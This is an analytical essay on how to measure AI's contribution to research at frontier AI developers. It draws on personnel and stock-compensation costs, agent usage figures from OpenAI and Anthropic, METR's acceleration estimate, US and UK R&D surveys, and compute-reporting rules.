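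People also accept lower pay for work they believe in. Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war* reports Amodei's claim that some Anthropic employees turned Meta down without talking to Zuckerberg. The investment firm SignalFire found that 80% of Anthropic's hires between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If Anthropic can keep good researchers for less money, comparing pay across companies will understate their quality.

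Retention pay raises staff costs without adding staff. OpenAI responded to Meta's offers with a bonus of $1.5 million for staff it wanted to keep, who stayed in the same jobs. According to The Decoder, Anthropic limited a 2025 share buyback to people who had been with the company for at least two years, so eligibility depended on tenure rather than output.

When a company hires a researcher from a rival, it is partly paying for knowledge of the rival's methods, including which experiments failed. The new employer benefits from that knowledge mostly once, but the pay continues for years. Moving a researcher from OpenAI to Meta at triple the pay also leaves the industry with the same number of researchers.

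### When the share price rises

In June 2025 Amodei received 1,717,000 restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that depend on conditions such as staying at the company. They were worth $9.26 million at the time and about $30.3 million at the end of the year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). At the $83 price of the November 2026 listing, they would be worth over $142 million, although his job stayed the same throughout.

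Whether this affects a pay series depends on when the source values the shares. Company accounts normally fix the cost of a grant when the company makes it, while other measures follow the share price. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, earned $10.9 million in 2025 by the standard measure and $213.9 million by "compensation actually paid", which includes changes in the value of shares he hasn't yet received, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei made $18 million in 2025* (2026).

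NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) gives the largest figure of this kind. It values the staff's options and restricted stock at $232.5 billion, or nearly $44 million per employee. This figure can't be used as annual pay because it covers several years of grants and most of it comes from the rise in the share price.

Fixing the cost at the grant date doesn't remove the problem, because new grants cost more as the share price rises. Investors paid the equivalent of $5.61 a share in March 2025 and $58.90 in May 2026, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026), so a grant of the same number of shares would have cost about ten times as much at the later price. Anthropic could have granted fewer shares per person, but its stock-based pay still rose from $286 million in the first half of 2025 to $2.2 billion a year later, as NDTV Profit's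 *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026) reports. That is a 7.7-fold increase, while headcount grew less than threefold.

### Anthropic's personnel costs by quarter

Teknófilo's *Anthropic gasta más de 95.000 € al mes por empleado* (2026) gives a nine-month total of $4.863 billion. The figure for the first quarter of 2026 in the table below is that total minus the figures for the two later quarters.

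| Quarter | Personnel | Compute and infrastructure | Personnel as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $0.49 billion | $2.05 billion | 19% |
| Q1 2026 | $1.30 billion | $3.39 billion | 28% |
| Q2 2026 | $1.86 billion | $5.56 billion | 25% |
| Q3 2026 | $1.71 billion | $9.9 billion | 15% |

Over the year, Anthropic's personnel costs rose 3.5-fold and its headcount 2.7-fold. The quarterly changes make it hard to believe that the difference reflects better hires. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, personnel costs fell by 8%, while headcount would have grown by about 28% if hiring continued at the year's average rate. Stock charges are the most likely cause of the drop. In April, Anthropic arranged for current and former staff, among others, to sell $4.66 billion of shares (IBTimes UK gives the amount). Part of a similar buyback in 2025 counted as pay for its top executives,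 so the April sale may have inflated personnel costs in the second quarter.

The $2.0 billion charge for donation matching in the third quarter is a clearer case, because it depended on when employees chose to give and on the share price, and the shares went to charities. When an employee gives vested shares to charity, Anthropic may add a gift of its own shares, matching one for one for staff who received their offers since May 17, 2024. Employees donated shares in August, and in October Anthropic delivered its matching gift of about 28 million shares, which Protos calculates were worth about $71 each. At the $14.10 that investors paid in September 2025, the same gift would have cost about $0.4 billion.

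The donation charge exceeds the quarter's personnel cost, so Anthropic must have recorded it somewhere else. It would still distort any estimate that counts all spending except compute as staff costs, as outsiders had to do when they had only leaked totals. By that method, "staff" costs rose 52%, from $5.0 billion in the second quarter to $7.6 billion in the third. Without the charge, they rose about 12%. With r = 1 and a = 0.6, including the charge would make the quarter's residual 0.12 too small, which is half of a typical quarter's growth in algorithmic efficiency.

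A much larger jump should appear in the accounts for the fourth quarter. Until its listing, Anthropic had recorded no cost for its restricted stock units, because staff would receive the shares only if the company went public. NDTV Profit reports that a listing on June 30 would have triggered a charge of $2.9 billion for work already done and another $23.7 billion later. *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars* reports that the later filing put the immediate charge at $8.2 billion and the rest at $24.1 billion over about two years. The two totals nearly match once the $5.8 billion of units granted after June is added to the first ($32.4 billion against $32.3 billion).

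If other personnel costs stay at $1.7 billion, the fourth quarter's total will be almost $10 billion, nearly six times the third quarter's. An analyst who treated this increase as growth in labor would get a residual about 0.6 too small, an error more than twice as large as a normal quarter's growth in efficiency. To correct the series, the analyst would have to assign the $8.2 billion to the quarters in which employees earned it.

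### Staff's share of research costs

Pay data also help to set the equation's weight 1 − a, which comes from staff's share of research spending. The best-known estimate is by Cottier and colleagues, who calculated the full development cost of GPT-3, GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra, including experiments. Staff accounted for 29–49% of that cost with equity included, and 19–33% without it (22–33% in the paper's introduction). The range with equity would put a between 0.51 and 0.71.

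"The rising costs of training frontier AI models" estimates labor from the number of contributors named for each model, assuming that most spent about 20% of their time on it. Its estimate that staff made up 49% of Gemini Ultra's development cost is probably too high, as the paper acknowledges, because Google credited 941 people and OpenAI only 284 for GPT-4. The paper also prices chips at the cost of owning them, which was about half the cost of renting. At rental prices, a staff share of 40% would drop to 25%. The paper also assumes that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, whereas OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost about ten times as much as its final runs.

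Newer accounts allow a direct comparison, although they cover all staff, not just researchers. Epoch AI took the figures for MiniMax and Z.ai from their listing documents.

| Company and period | Staff | Research compute | Staff as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $72 million | $183 million | 28% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $48 million | $142 million | 25% |
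| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $3.15 billion | At least $5.93 billion | At most 35% |

Anthropic's 35% leaves out restricted stock. Adding the $2.9 billion that staff had earned by June 30 would raise the share to about half. That overstates the share, because staff earned some of the stock before 2026. If research staff account for only 40% of personnel costs, an invented but plausible figure, the share would be 17% without the restricted stock and 29% with it.

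Based on these figures, a for Anthropic could be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.83. Spending on research compute rose about fivefold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while headcount rose about 2.7-fold. Because these growth rates differ so much, moving a from one end of the range to the other changes the residual by 0.2, which is twice the error from ignoring researcher quality in the example with two pay grades. Correcting for quality would require headcounts and pay by grade for the same group of researchers, which no frontier developer publishes.

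## The developers' own use of their models

Measuring AI's contribution directly, instead of as a residual, requires records of how much work AI systems did for a developer's researchers and how useful that work was. Developers have such records, but outsiders see very little of them. A bank's payments for using Claude show up in Anthropic's revenue, but nobody pays a market price when an Anthropic researcher uses it. Anthropic only bears the cost of the chips, which goes into its research expense along with the cost of training runs and experiments.

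Watching how fast models improve cannot replace such records. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that any speedup becomes visible only after a new model exists.

### Spending by OpenAI's researchers

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps. OpenAI values its researchers' use of these agents at API prices, the list prices it charges outside programmers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave the first figures in September, and OpenAI updated them in November. The table's April to July figures are Willison's (2026) readings of OpenAI's chart, and its September figures come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

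| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | About $50 | |
| June | About $150 | |
| July | $150–165 | |
| Mid-August | Over $600 | Over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

On October 5, Epoch AI concluded from breakpoint fits that this spending had recently been doubling about once a month. A breakpoint fit draws one straight line through the logarithm of spending before some date and another after it, usually choosing the date that fits best. The slope of the second line is the recent growth rate. Doubling every month for a year would multiply spending by about 4,000.

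OpenAI's later figures agree with this on average. Median spending quadrupled between mid-August and October, doubling about once a month, and the increase since April averages one doubling every 1.1 months. But spending hardly changed from June to July and then roughly quadrupled by mid-August. Willison guesses that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

With such a short series, the result can depend heavily on where the break is. Anthropic fitted the same kind of trend to its models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index. According to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, growth rose 1.86-fold with the break at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28-fold with the break at the next model, Opus 4.6.

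An attribution study also needs total use, which the median doesn't show well because a few people use far more than everyone else. In October, average spending per researcher must have been at least $3,260 a day, since a tenth of researchers spent at least $23,000 and another 40% spent at least $2,400. If spending follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average was about $11,000. The same assumption gives about $3,800 for August and $5,000 for September, so the average would have tripled from August to October while the median quadrupled.

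### What list prices distort

List prices include a profit margin, so they overstate what the agents cost OpenAI. A constant margin doesn't affect the growth rate, but changes in list prices do. *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* notes that OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April at twice the price of GPT-5.4. A researcher who switched models and used the same number of tokens would have doubled their recorded spending without getting any more text from the agents.

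By contrast, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year. The same amount of money therefore buys much more capable help over time. Spending figures can overstate the growth in tokens while understating the growth in useful work.

Researchers also don't pay these prices themselves. Someone who uses $23,000 of tokens a day might use far fewer if the money came out of their team's budget, so the figure doesn't show that the work was worth $23,000.

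Hours of agent activity, unlike spending, don't depend on model prices. OpenAI counts eight hours of agent activity as one agent-workday. In mid-August its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, whereas before June agents had worked fewer hours in total than people. The Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) puts the latest figure at 5.7, up from 0.5. This ratio therefore rose about 1.8-fold after mid-August, while median spending quadrupled. A study using the spending figures would find more than twice as much growth in AI labor, on a logarithmic scale, as one using the hours. More expensive models or agents that produce more tokens per hour could explain the gap.

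### From agent hours to research

An agent-workday is not equivalent to a researcher's workday. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the rates were 23% and 13%. The agents succeeded at 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25% of attempts to write code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI warns that the rates also depend on which tasks researchers delegate, so part of the change may come from a different mix of tasks.

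OpenAI also reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but acknowledges that its available compute had also grown a lot. Researchers with more chips would have run more experiments even without agents.

Staff opinions offer another estimate of the agents' value. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organization what they would give up to keep coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its headcount. In the growth-accounting equation, those two losses reduce research effort equally if compute's weight a is 0.59, close to the 0.6 used in earlier examples. Each loss would then cut research effort by 19%, so the trade is even if the agents raise research effort by about 23%.

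If the whole 23% came within a year, it would add 0.21 to the growth of research effort. With r equal to 1, that is almost a quarter of a typical year's growth in algorithmic efficiency. But people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an Anthropic risk report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The OpenAI question is also about a three-month loss, and a team that lost its agents for longer might adapt.

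So far, the models' capabilities have accelerated much less than agent use. OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. That is only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the frontier since late 2024.

### Anthropic's index and its 30,000 agents

Anthropic publishes a different measure, the R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude worked at AL4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above,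 and none was at AL5.

Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, which its own models rated. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. A newer model might rate the same records differently, which would make it hard to compare different months.

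The share of work Claude does, even if measured accurately, isn't enough to calculate how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and without supervision, and everything else took as long as before, the same work would take 26% less time and research would go 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be smaller, because people still supervise Claude and some of the 26% may be work that nobody would have done without it. It could also be larger, because Claude helps with most of the other work too.

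Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. They made more than a billion decisions that month, or about one every 80 seconds per agent, so most of them were probably active. If 30,000 agents ran day and night, they would complete 90,000 eight-hour agent-workdays every day. Anthropic had roughly 4,900 employees at the time, so that would be about 18 agent-workdays per employee, compared with OpenAI's 3.1 per researcher. The two ratios are not directly comparable, because each company decides what counts as one agent and OpenAI excludes employees outside its research organization.

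Naam complains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic has released less detailed data than OpenAI. For example, Anthropic has published no success rates by task length that an outsider could compare with OpenAI's.

### Lines of code

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of the company's merged code (code accepted into its software) at over 80% in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's prospectus reports a 45-fold rise in daily code per engineer between 2024 and the third quarter of 2026. These two figures are hard to reconcile. If engineers wrote no more by hand in 2026 than in 2024, a 45-fold rise means Claude wrote about 98% of the code, so either Claude's share rose a lot after May or the two figures cover different code.

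Neither figure measures research output. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, estimated in October 2025 that AI probably makes engineers less than twice as productive even when it writes 90% of their code, because it makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value. Human review can also limit output. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that it has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If review sets the pace, doubling the amount of code Claude writes only increases the amount waiting for review.

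A study that treated the 45-fold rise as a rise in labor productivity would get absurd results. The rise is equivalent to a growth rate of 1.8 a year over the roughly two years between the periods. With r = 1 and a = 0.6, it would account for about 0.7 a year of efficiency growth, leaving only 0.2 for all the new chips and employees. The problem is worse for OpenAI. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that the typical research employee's output has risen 124-fold since December, but nobody at OpenAI claims that the company is doing 124 times as much research.

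### Has AI doubled Anthropic's progress?

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The company's statements about how close it is to the threshold seem to conflict. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, in its August risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. In its November prospectus, it told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently.

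METR published its own investigation of Anthropic on November 5, between the system card and the final prospectus. Anthropic had let METR's researchers interview its staff and see benchmark scores for unreleased models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

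METR's doubling compares Anthropic's progress now with its progress in an earlier period, so it includes the effects of every cause. The system card's finding is about whether AI alone has doubled progress, which means comparing today's progress with what it would be without AI. The table converts one into the other, assuming that AI contributed nothing in the earlier period.

| Speedup over the earlier period | Speedup from AI if it caused 50% of the acceleration | If 75% | If 100% |
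|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.1× | 1.2× | 1.3× |
| 2× | 1.3× | 1.6× | 2× |
| 3× | 1.5× | 2× | 3× |

For example, if progress doubled and AI caused 75% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.25 times its old rate, and the speedup from AI would be 2 ÷ 1.25, or 1.6. That is close to the speedup of at least 1.5 that thezvi reports from the Opus 5.5 system card. METR's central estimate therefore doesn't contradict the system card, though the upper part of METR's range does.

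The estimated speedup also depends on which models are included. According to thezvi, including recent unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Companies put warnings about the future, such as "may be met imminently", in prospectuses partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to sound close to the threshold. As thezvi reads the prospectus, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to competitors if it fails.

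Outsiders can't check how METR separated AI's contribution from that of compute and staff, because Anthropic redacted much of the analysis. Anthropic's compute spending was already growing about fourfold a year before 2026, so a surge in total compute doesn't obviously explain the speedup, but a shift of chips from serving customers to training could. In a reply reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but cautioned that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He defended the redactions as a way to avoid showing others how to go faster, and promised a report from Anthropic in the following weeks.

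Researchers also disagree about how much more productive staff would have to be for overall progress to double. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes Anthropic's estimate that it would take about ten times the fourfold productivity gain associated with Claude Mythos Preview, or roughly 40-fold. Its author guesses that fivefold would be enough, and puts the figure from another group's forecasting model at around eightfold. If progress rises in proportion to research effort, the growth-accounting equation gives:

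> productivity gain needed to double progress = 2^(1 ÷ (1 − a))

A fivefold requirement corresponds to *a* = 0.57, an eightfold one to 0.67 and a 40-fold one to 0.81. Anthropic's accounts are compatible with all three, since they only place *a* between 0.5 and 0.83.

### Counting the same chips twice

A study can count the chip-hours used to run agents as either research compute or AI labor. If it combines figures from different sources, it can easily count them as both.

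Suppose a developer's research compute grows from 100 to 300 units in a year, and the part that runs agents grows from 5 to 100. Its research staff grow from 100 to 150 people, and one unit of agent compute does as much work as one researcher. Algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold, or 0.92 on a logarithmic scale. With r = 1 and a = 0.6, the study can reach any of these results:

| Treatment of the agents' chips | Compute growth | Labor growth | Explained by both | Residual |
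|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 3× | 1.5× | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Left out of both | 2.1× | 1.5× | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| AI labor only | 2.1× | 2.4× | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| Both compute and AI labor | 3× | 2.4× | 1.01 | −0.09 |

An analyst who takes the residual as AI's contribution would credit AI with 10% of the year's progress in the first row and 34% in the second. Both calculations are legitimate. The 34% is an estimate of how much progress depended on the agents, while the 10% is what they added beyond what the same chips would have contributed as ordinary research compute. If the developer could have used those chips for experiments, the 10% is a better guide to what it gained by running agents.

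In the third row, the labor term includes part of AI's contribution. The agents account for 0.18 of the 0.79, and some of the remaining 0.12 may also come from them. The last row counts the chips twice, so the inputs appear to account for more progress than occurred. An analyst might wrongly conclude from this that research had become less productive.

Counting the chips that run agents as labor also changes the weights. If the developer spent $60 million on research compute and $40 million on staff, and a third of the compute ran agents, a would fall from 0.6 to 0.4. The residual in the third row would barely change, but the part credited directly to agents would rise from 0.18 to 0.28.

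Anthropic's figures on safety research put a rough limit on how large this problem could be at the company. During a week in July, safety work took about 6% of the compute for AI research and development, and about 12% of the compute for "AI-driven" research and development. If the AI-driven work is part of all research and development, it used at most half of that compute, because otherwise its safety work alone would exceed 6% of the total. Business Today reports that Anthropic calls both shares conservative estimates, so the limit isn't exact. Anthropic must have measured the AI-driven total to calculate the 12%, but published only the safety share.

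It's also unclear what "AI-driven" covers. If an agent starts an experiment, running the agent counts as internal use, but running the experiment counts as experimental compute, as it would if a person had started it. A study that moved both out of research compute would credit AI with progress that came from the experimental compute.

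## What national research statistics record about AI development

Companies decide what to reveal about their use of AI, but US law requires them to answer government surveys about their research. From 2019 to 2024, the main one was the Business Enterprise Research and Development (BERD) Survey, which the Census Bureau ran with the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the National Science Foundation. They collected figures that outsiders lack, including the number of researchers at each company and how its research budget divides between pay and other costs. But they publish only totals for groups of companies.

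### What counts as research and development

Most countries' research statistics follow the Frascati Manual, a guide from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The manual defines research and development (R&D) as work that aims to increase the stock of knowledge or find new applications for it. The work must be novel, creative, systematic and uncertain in its outcome, and others must be able to transfer or reproduce the results.

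The Census Bureau's *Question By Question Guidance* for the 2024 survey has almost the same definition. Software work counts only if it involves uncertainty and aims to close a gap in knowledge. Routine debugging and new software based on known methods don't count. Most of the examples come from drugs, defense and ordinary software, so applying the rules to a frontier AI developer takes some interpretation.

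| Activity | Does it count as R&D? | Likely cost line |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | Usually | Depreciation if the developer owns the chips, "other purchased services" if it rents computing time |
| Ablation experiment | Yes | Same as for a pretraining run |
| Buying training data | Yes, if the data are for research | Royalties and licensing fees, or amortization if the company treats a long license as an asset |
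| Renting cloud compute | The part used for research | "Other purchased services", or leased equipment |
| Running agents to write code | Only if the code is part of research | Same as for other compute |

An ablation experiment is the clearest case of research, because its purpose is to find something out. A pretraining run at a new scale or with a new design should also count, because its outcome is uncertain. But if a developer repeats a proven recipe just to update a product, the run looks more like new software based on known methods. Agents' work should be classified by the task, so fixing bugs in a billing system isn't research, whether a person or an agent does it.

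Companies also have to divide their R&D between research, which aims at knowledge, and development, which aims at products. This split would show how much AI developers spend on experiments if they reported ablations as research and final training runs as development. But most of their experiments are meant to improve the next model, so a company could just as reasonably report them as development.

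The cost lines don't isolate compute either. "Other purchased services" includes computing time for simulations, along with hazardous waste disposal and payments to patients in clinical trials. According to NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development (BERD) Survey 2022* (2024), R&D expense excludes the purchase of long-lived assets but includes their depreciation. If a developer stopped renting computing time and bought its own chips, the cost would therefore move to depreciation and enter its reported R&D only gradually.

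For a listed company, the total would add little to the published accounts, because the Census Bureau tells such companies to start from the R&D expense in those accounts. The breakdown would be much more useful because it separates R&D employees' salaries from their stock-based pay, and both from the lines that contain compute. With Anthropic's answers, an analyst could estimate a, compute's weight in the growth-accounting equation, without guessing how much of the company's personnel cost goes to researchers. The survey also covers domestic capital expenditure for R&D, which Alphabet and Meta don't publish, though they would still have to decide how much of the cost of chips with several uses to count as R&D.

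### Counting researchers by their time

The Census Bureau asks for both a headcount of R&D employees and a full-time-equivalent count, which adjusts for people who split their time between research and other work. This would help with companies like Anthropic, where everyone on the technical staff has the same title.

Suppose a developer has 600 full-time researchers and 400 engineers who spend 30% of their time on research. A year later it has 700 researchers and 900 such engineers.

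| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 1,000 | 1,600 | 1.6× |
| Full-time equivalents | 720 | 970 | 1.35× |

A study that used the headcount would overestimate staff growth by 0.17 on a logarithmic scale. With r = 1 and a = 0.6, its residual would be 0.07 too small.

The figures for full-time equivalents cover only domestic employees and are based on headcount for the pay period that includes March 12. If a company grew steadily by a factor of 2.7 over the year, its March headcount would be about 29% below the year's average, which would make pay per researcher look too high.

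The staff figures don't include AI agents. The Census Bureau classifies people who design experiments as researchers and people who run them as technicians. If agents took over the technicians' work, a company's R&D staff could shrink while it did more research, and its compute costs would be the only clue to the reason.

### How much US companies spend on AI research

In the survey, companies separately report what percentage of their domestic R&D was for AI. The Census Bureau defines AI broadly enough to include speech recognition, recommender systems and sales forecasting. Companies include the full cost of any project that involves AI, even if the project has other uses. The resulting figure therefore covers much more than frontier model development.

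NCSES's *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others* reports that companies performed $691.5 billion of R&D in the United States in 2022, of which $37.0 billion, or 5%, was AI research.

| Industry | AI research, 2022 |
|---|---|
| Information | $15.8 billion |
| – Software publishers | $3.8 billion |
| – Data processing and hosting | $4.1 billion |
| – Telecommunications | $0.2 billion |
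| – Other information | $7.7 billion |
| Computer and electronic products | $8.1 billion |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | $6.2 billion |
| All other industries | $6.9 billion |

A company like OpenAI could plausibly count as a software publisher, a hosting company or a provider of scientific research services. NCSES generally classifies a company by the line of business in which it does most of its domestic R&D, so if a developer described itself differently, billions of dollars could move from one industry to another in the statistics.

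The 2022 total was 28% higher than the $28.9 billion that NCSES's *U.S. business R&D performed, by industry and select technology focus* (2024) reports for 2021. This growth rate is unreliable, and NCSES flags the 2022 total because more than half of it comes from filling in missing answers and giving extra weight to companies that did respond.

The 2022 total also predates most of the growth at frontier developers. OpenAI alone recorded $19.18 billion of research and development spending in 2025, more than half of what all US companies spent on AI research in 2022.

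Figures for business R&D as a whole are more recent but provide even less information about AI. NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* covers 2023. SSTI's *Useful Stats* reports a total of $765 billion for 2024 and an increase of 6.9%, though the two totals imply 6.0%.

### Late figures and changing surveys

NCSES released the data from its *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey 2023* on September 30, 2025, according to the survey's catalog entry, which was 21 months after the end of 2023. By contrast, Anthropic published its accounts for the third quarter of 2026 about a month after the quarter ended. With a 21-month lag, research statistics for 2026, when agent use at OpenAI began to grow rapidly, would appear around September 2028.

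The lag could get longer. The Census Bureau's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey (BERD)* page states that the survey ended with the 2024 survey year and its questions moved to the Annual Business Survey. NCSES (2026) released the Annual Business Survey's 2023 data on August 17, 2026, more than 31 months after 2023 ended. The Census Bureau and NCSES's draft *Survey Operations Plan for the Annual Business Survey (ABS) Reference Year 2025* (2026) schedules collection of the 2025 data from May to December 2026.

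The merger also makes it harder to compare years. According to the Federal Register notice *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), combining the surveys required changes to the questions. The agencies rotate topics on and off the Annual Business Survey, so the AI figures may not continue in the same form.

The data already had a break in 2023. NCSES reports that some companies stopped including spending that didn't meet the definition of R&D, which noticeably lowered that year's total. NCSES didn't revise the earlier years, so a study comparing 2022 with 2023 would underestimate the growth of research spending, and its residual would be too large. These breaks partly undo one of the main advantages of official statistics, which is that everyone is supposed to answer the same questions every year.

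Companies are legally required to respond, but NCSES gives a response rate of 71% for 2023. Frontier developers are probably more likely to respond than the average company, because the Census Bureau always samples companies known to do a lot of R&D, and account managers follow up with the 100 largest.

### Why there are no figures for single companies

Federal law makes companies' survey answers confidential, so NCSES can't publish a figure that would reveal one company's spending. It replaces such figures with a "D" in its tables. It often has to withhold other figures, because readers could otherwise work out the missing one by subtraction.

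In its 2022 AI table, NCSES withholds AI research spending for three groups outside manufacturing: online retailers, transportation companies, and a mixed group of other industries. The published total for industries outside manufacturing is $24.7 billion, and the remaining groups add up to $23.2 billion, so the three withheld groups spent about $1.5 billion together. There is no way to tell how much of that online retailers spent.

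The statistics combine a small developer's spending with that of many other companies. Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023. If it was in the survey, its 2022 spending was part of the $876 million that about 570 companies with 50 to 99 employees spent on AI research. Frontier developers are now so large that the more likely problem is that a category isolating them would have too few members for NCSES to publish its figures.

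### The British survey

The UK's Office for National Statistics runs a similar compulsory survey, also based on the Frascati definition. It usually publishes results about a year after the reference year, faster than NCSES, but it also keeps individual companies' answers confidential.

The British survey matters most for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. The Census Bureau tells US companies to include all majority-owned subsidiaries, so Alphabet would report DeepMind's London research as foreign R&D, while the British survey would count it as domestic. An analyst who added Alphabet's worldwide R&D to DeepMind's British R&D would count the London work twice. The $37.0 billion for AI research covers only work done in the United States, so it omits DeepMind's London research.

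### AI models in the national accounts

Governments also use research surveys to compile national accounts, the statistics behind gross domestic product. The 2008 System of National Accounts, the international standard, treats R&D, software and databases as assets, so what a company spends to create them counts as investment. The assets then lose value over an assumed lifetime. The standard has no separate category for trained models. Statisticians could record a model as software or as R&D, but have to avoid counting it as both. They count the cost of organizing data in a database but not the value of the data itself.

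The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts recognizes data as an asset that companies produce. It also treats AI as a type of software and recommends that countries report it separately. Most countries plan to adopt the new rules around 2029 or 2030. The resulting statistics should eventually show more clearly how much a country invests in AI, but they won't measure how efficiently developers turn that investment into better models.

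Statisticians usually value software that a company makes for its own use at what it cost to make. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a model and, a year later, another $100 million on a much better one. Both enter the national accounts at $100 million. Unless statisticians adjust for the improvement with a price index, a study that measures output by this investment will find no gain in efficiency, and so no gain to attribute to AI.

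National accounts typically include software for several years, based on an assumed lifetime, but a frontier model may lose most of its commercial value within a year. The accounts could therefore show a growing stock of AI models that nobody uses anymore.

### Access to the underlying records

Researchers can apply to the Census Bureau to see individual companies' answers to the US survey. According to NCSES, the bureau considers each proposal's scientific merit, feasibility, benefit to the bureau and risk of disclosing confidential information. Approved researchers work in secure Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, and officials check their results before release. The UK offers accredited researchers a similar service.

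Economists have used confidential Census Bureau records to study which businesses adopt AI, but no published study appears to have used the research survey to examine frontier developers. A researcher who did couldn't publish the size of OpenAI's research staff or Anthropic's compute costs. Even an average for five developers might reveal too much, since each could subtract its own figure and work out the average for the other four.

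A statistical relationship across hundreds of companies would be easier to release. For example, researchers could estimate how readily companies replace staff with purchased computing when prices change. Whitfill and Wu studied a similar question with only 27 observations from four developers, while NCSES counts almost 4,000 companies that did AI research in 2022. But most of those companies weren't training large models, so the estimate might not apply to the ones that were.

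## Rules that make developers report compute

National research surveys collect data on companies' finances and staff. Since 2023, governments have also written rules that refer to compute, usually because they treat a very large training run as a sign that a model may be dangerous. These rules could supply figures missing from surveys and company accounts, such as the training compute of closed models.

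| Rule | What triggers it | What developers report | To whom, and how often | Compute figures published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | A model above 10^26 operations, or a large computing cluster | Training activities, security, safety tests; each cluster's location and power | Commerce Department, which sent one survey | None; revoked in January 2025 |
| Proposed US rule, September 2024 | A training run above 10^26, or a large cluster, under way or planned | A notice, then answers to questions | Commerce Department, quarterly | None; never took effect |
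| EU AI Act, notification | A model above 10^25 FLOP | Estimated training compute and the method used | European Commission, within two weeks | None so far |
| EU AI Act, documentation | Any general-purpose model, with some exemptions | Training compute, training time, energy use | The Commission's AI Office, on request | None |
| California's SB 53 | A model above 10^26 operations | Safety plans, model reports, incidents | The public and a state office | Not required |
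| New York's RAISE Act | A model above 10^26 operations | Safety plans and incidents | The public and a state office | Not required |

### The US order and the quarterly rule

President Biden's order of October 30, 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industries that matter to national defense. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, had to describe their training, the security of their models and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

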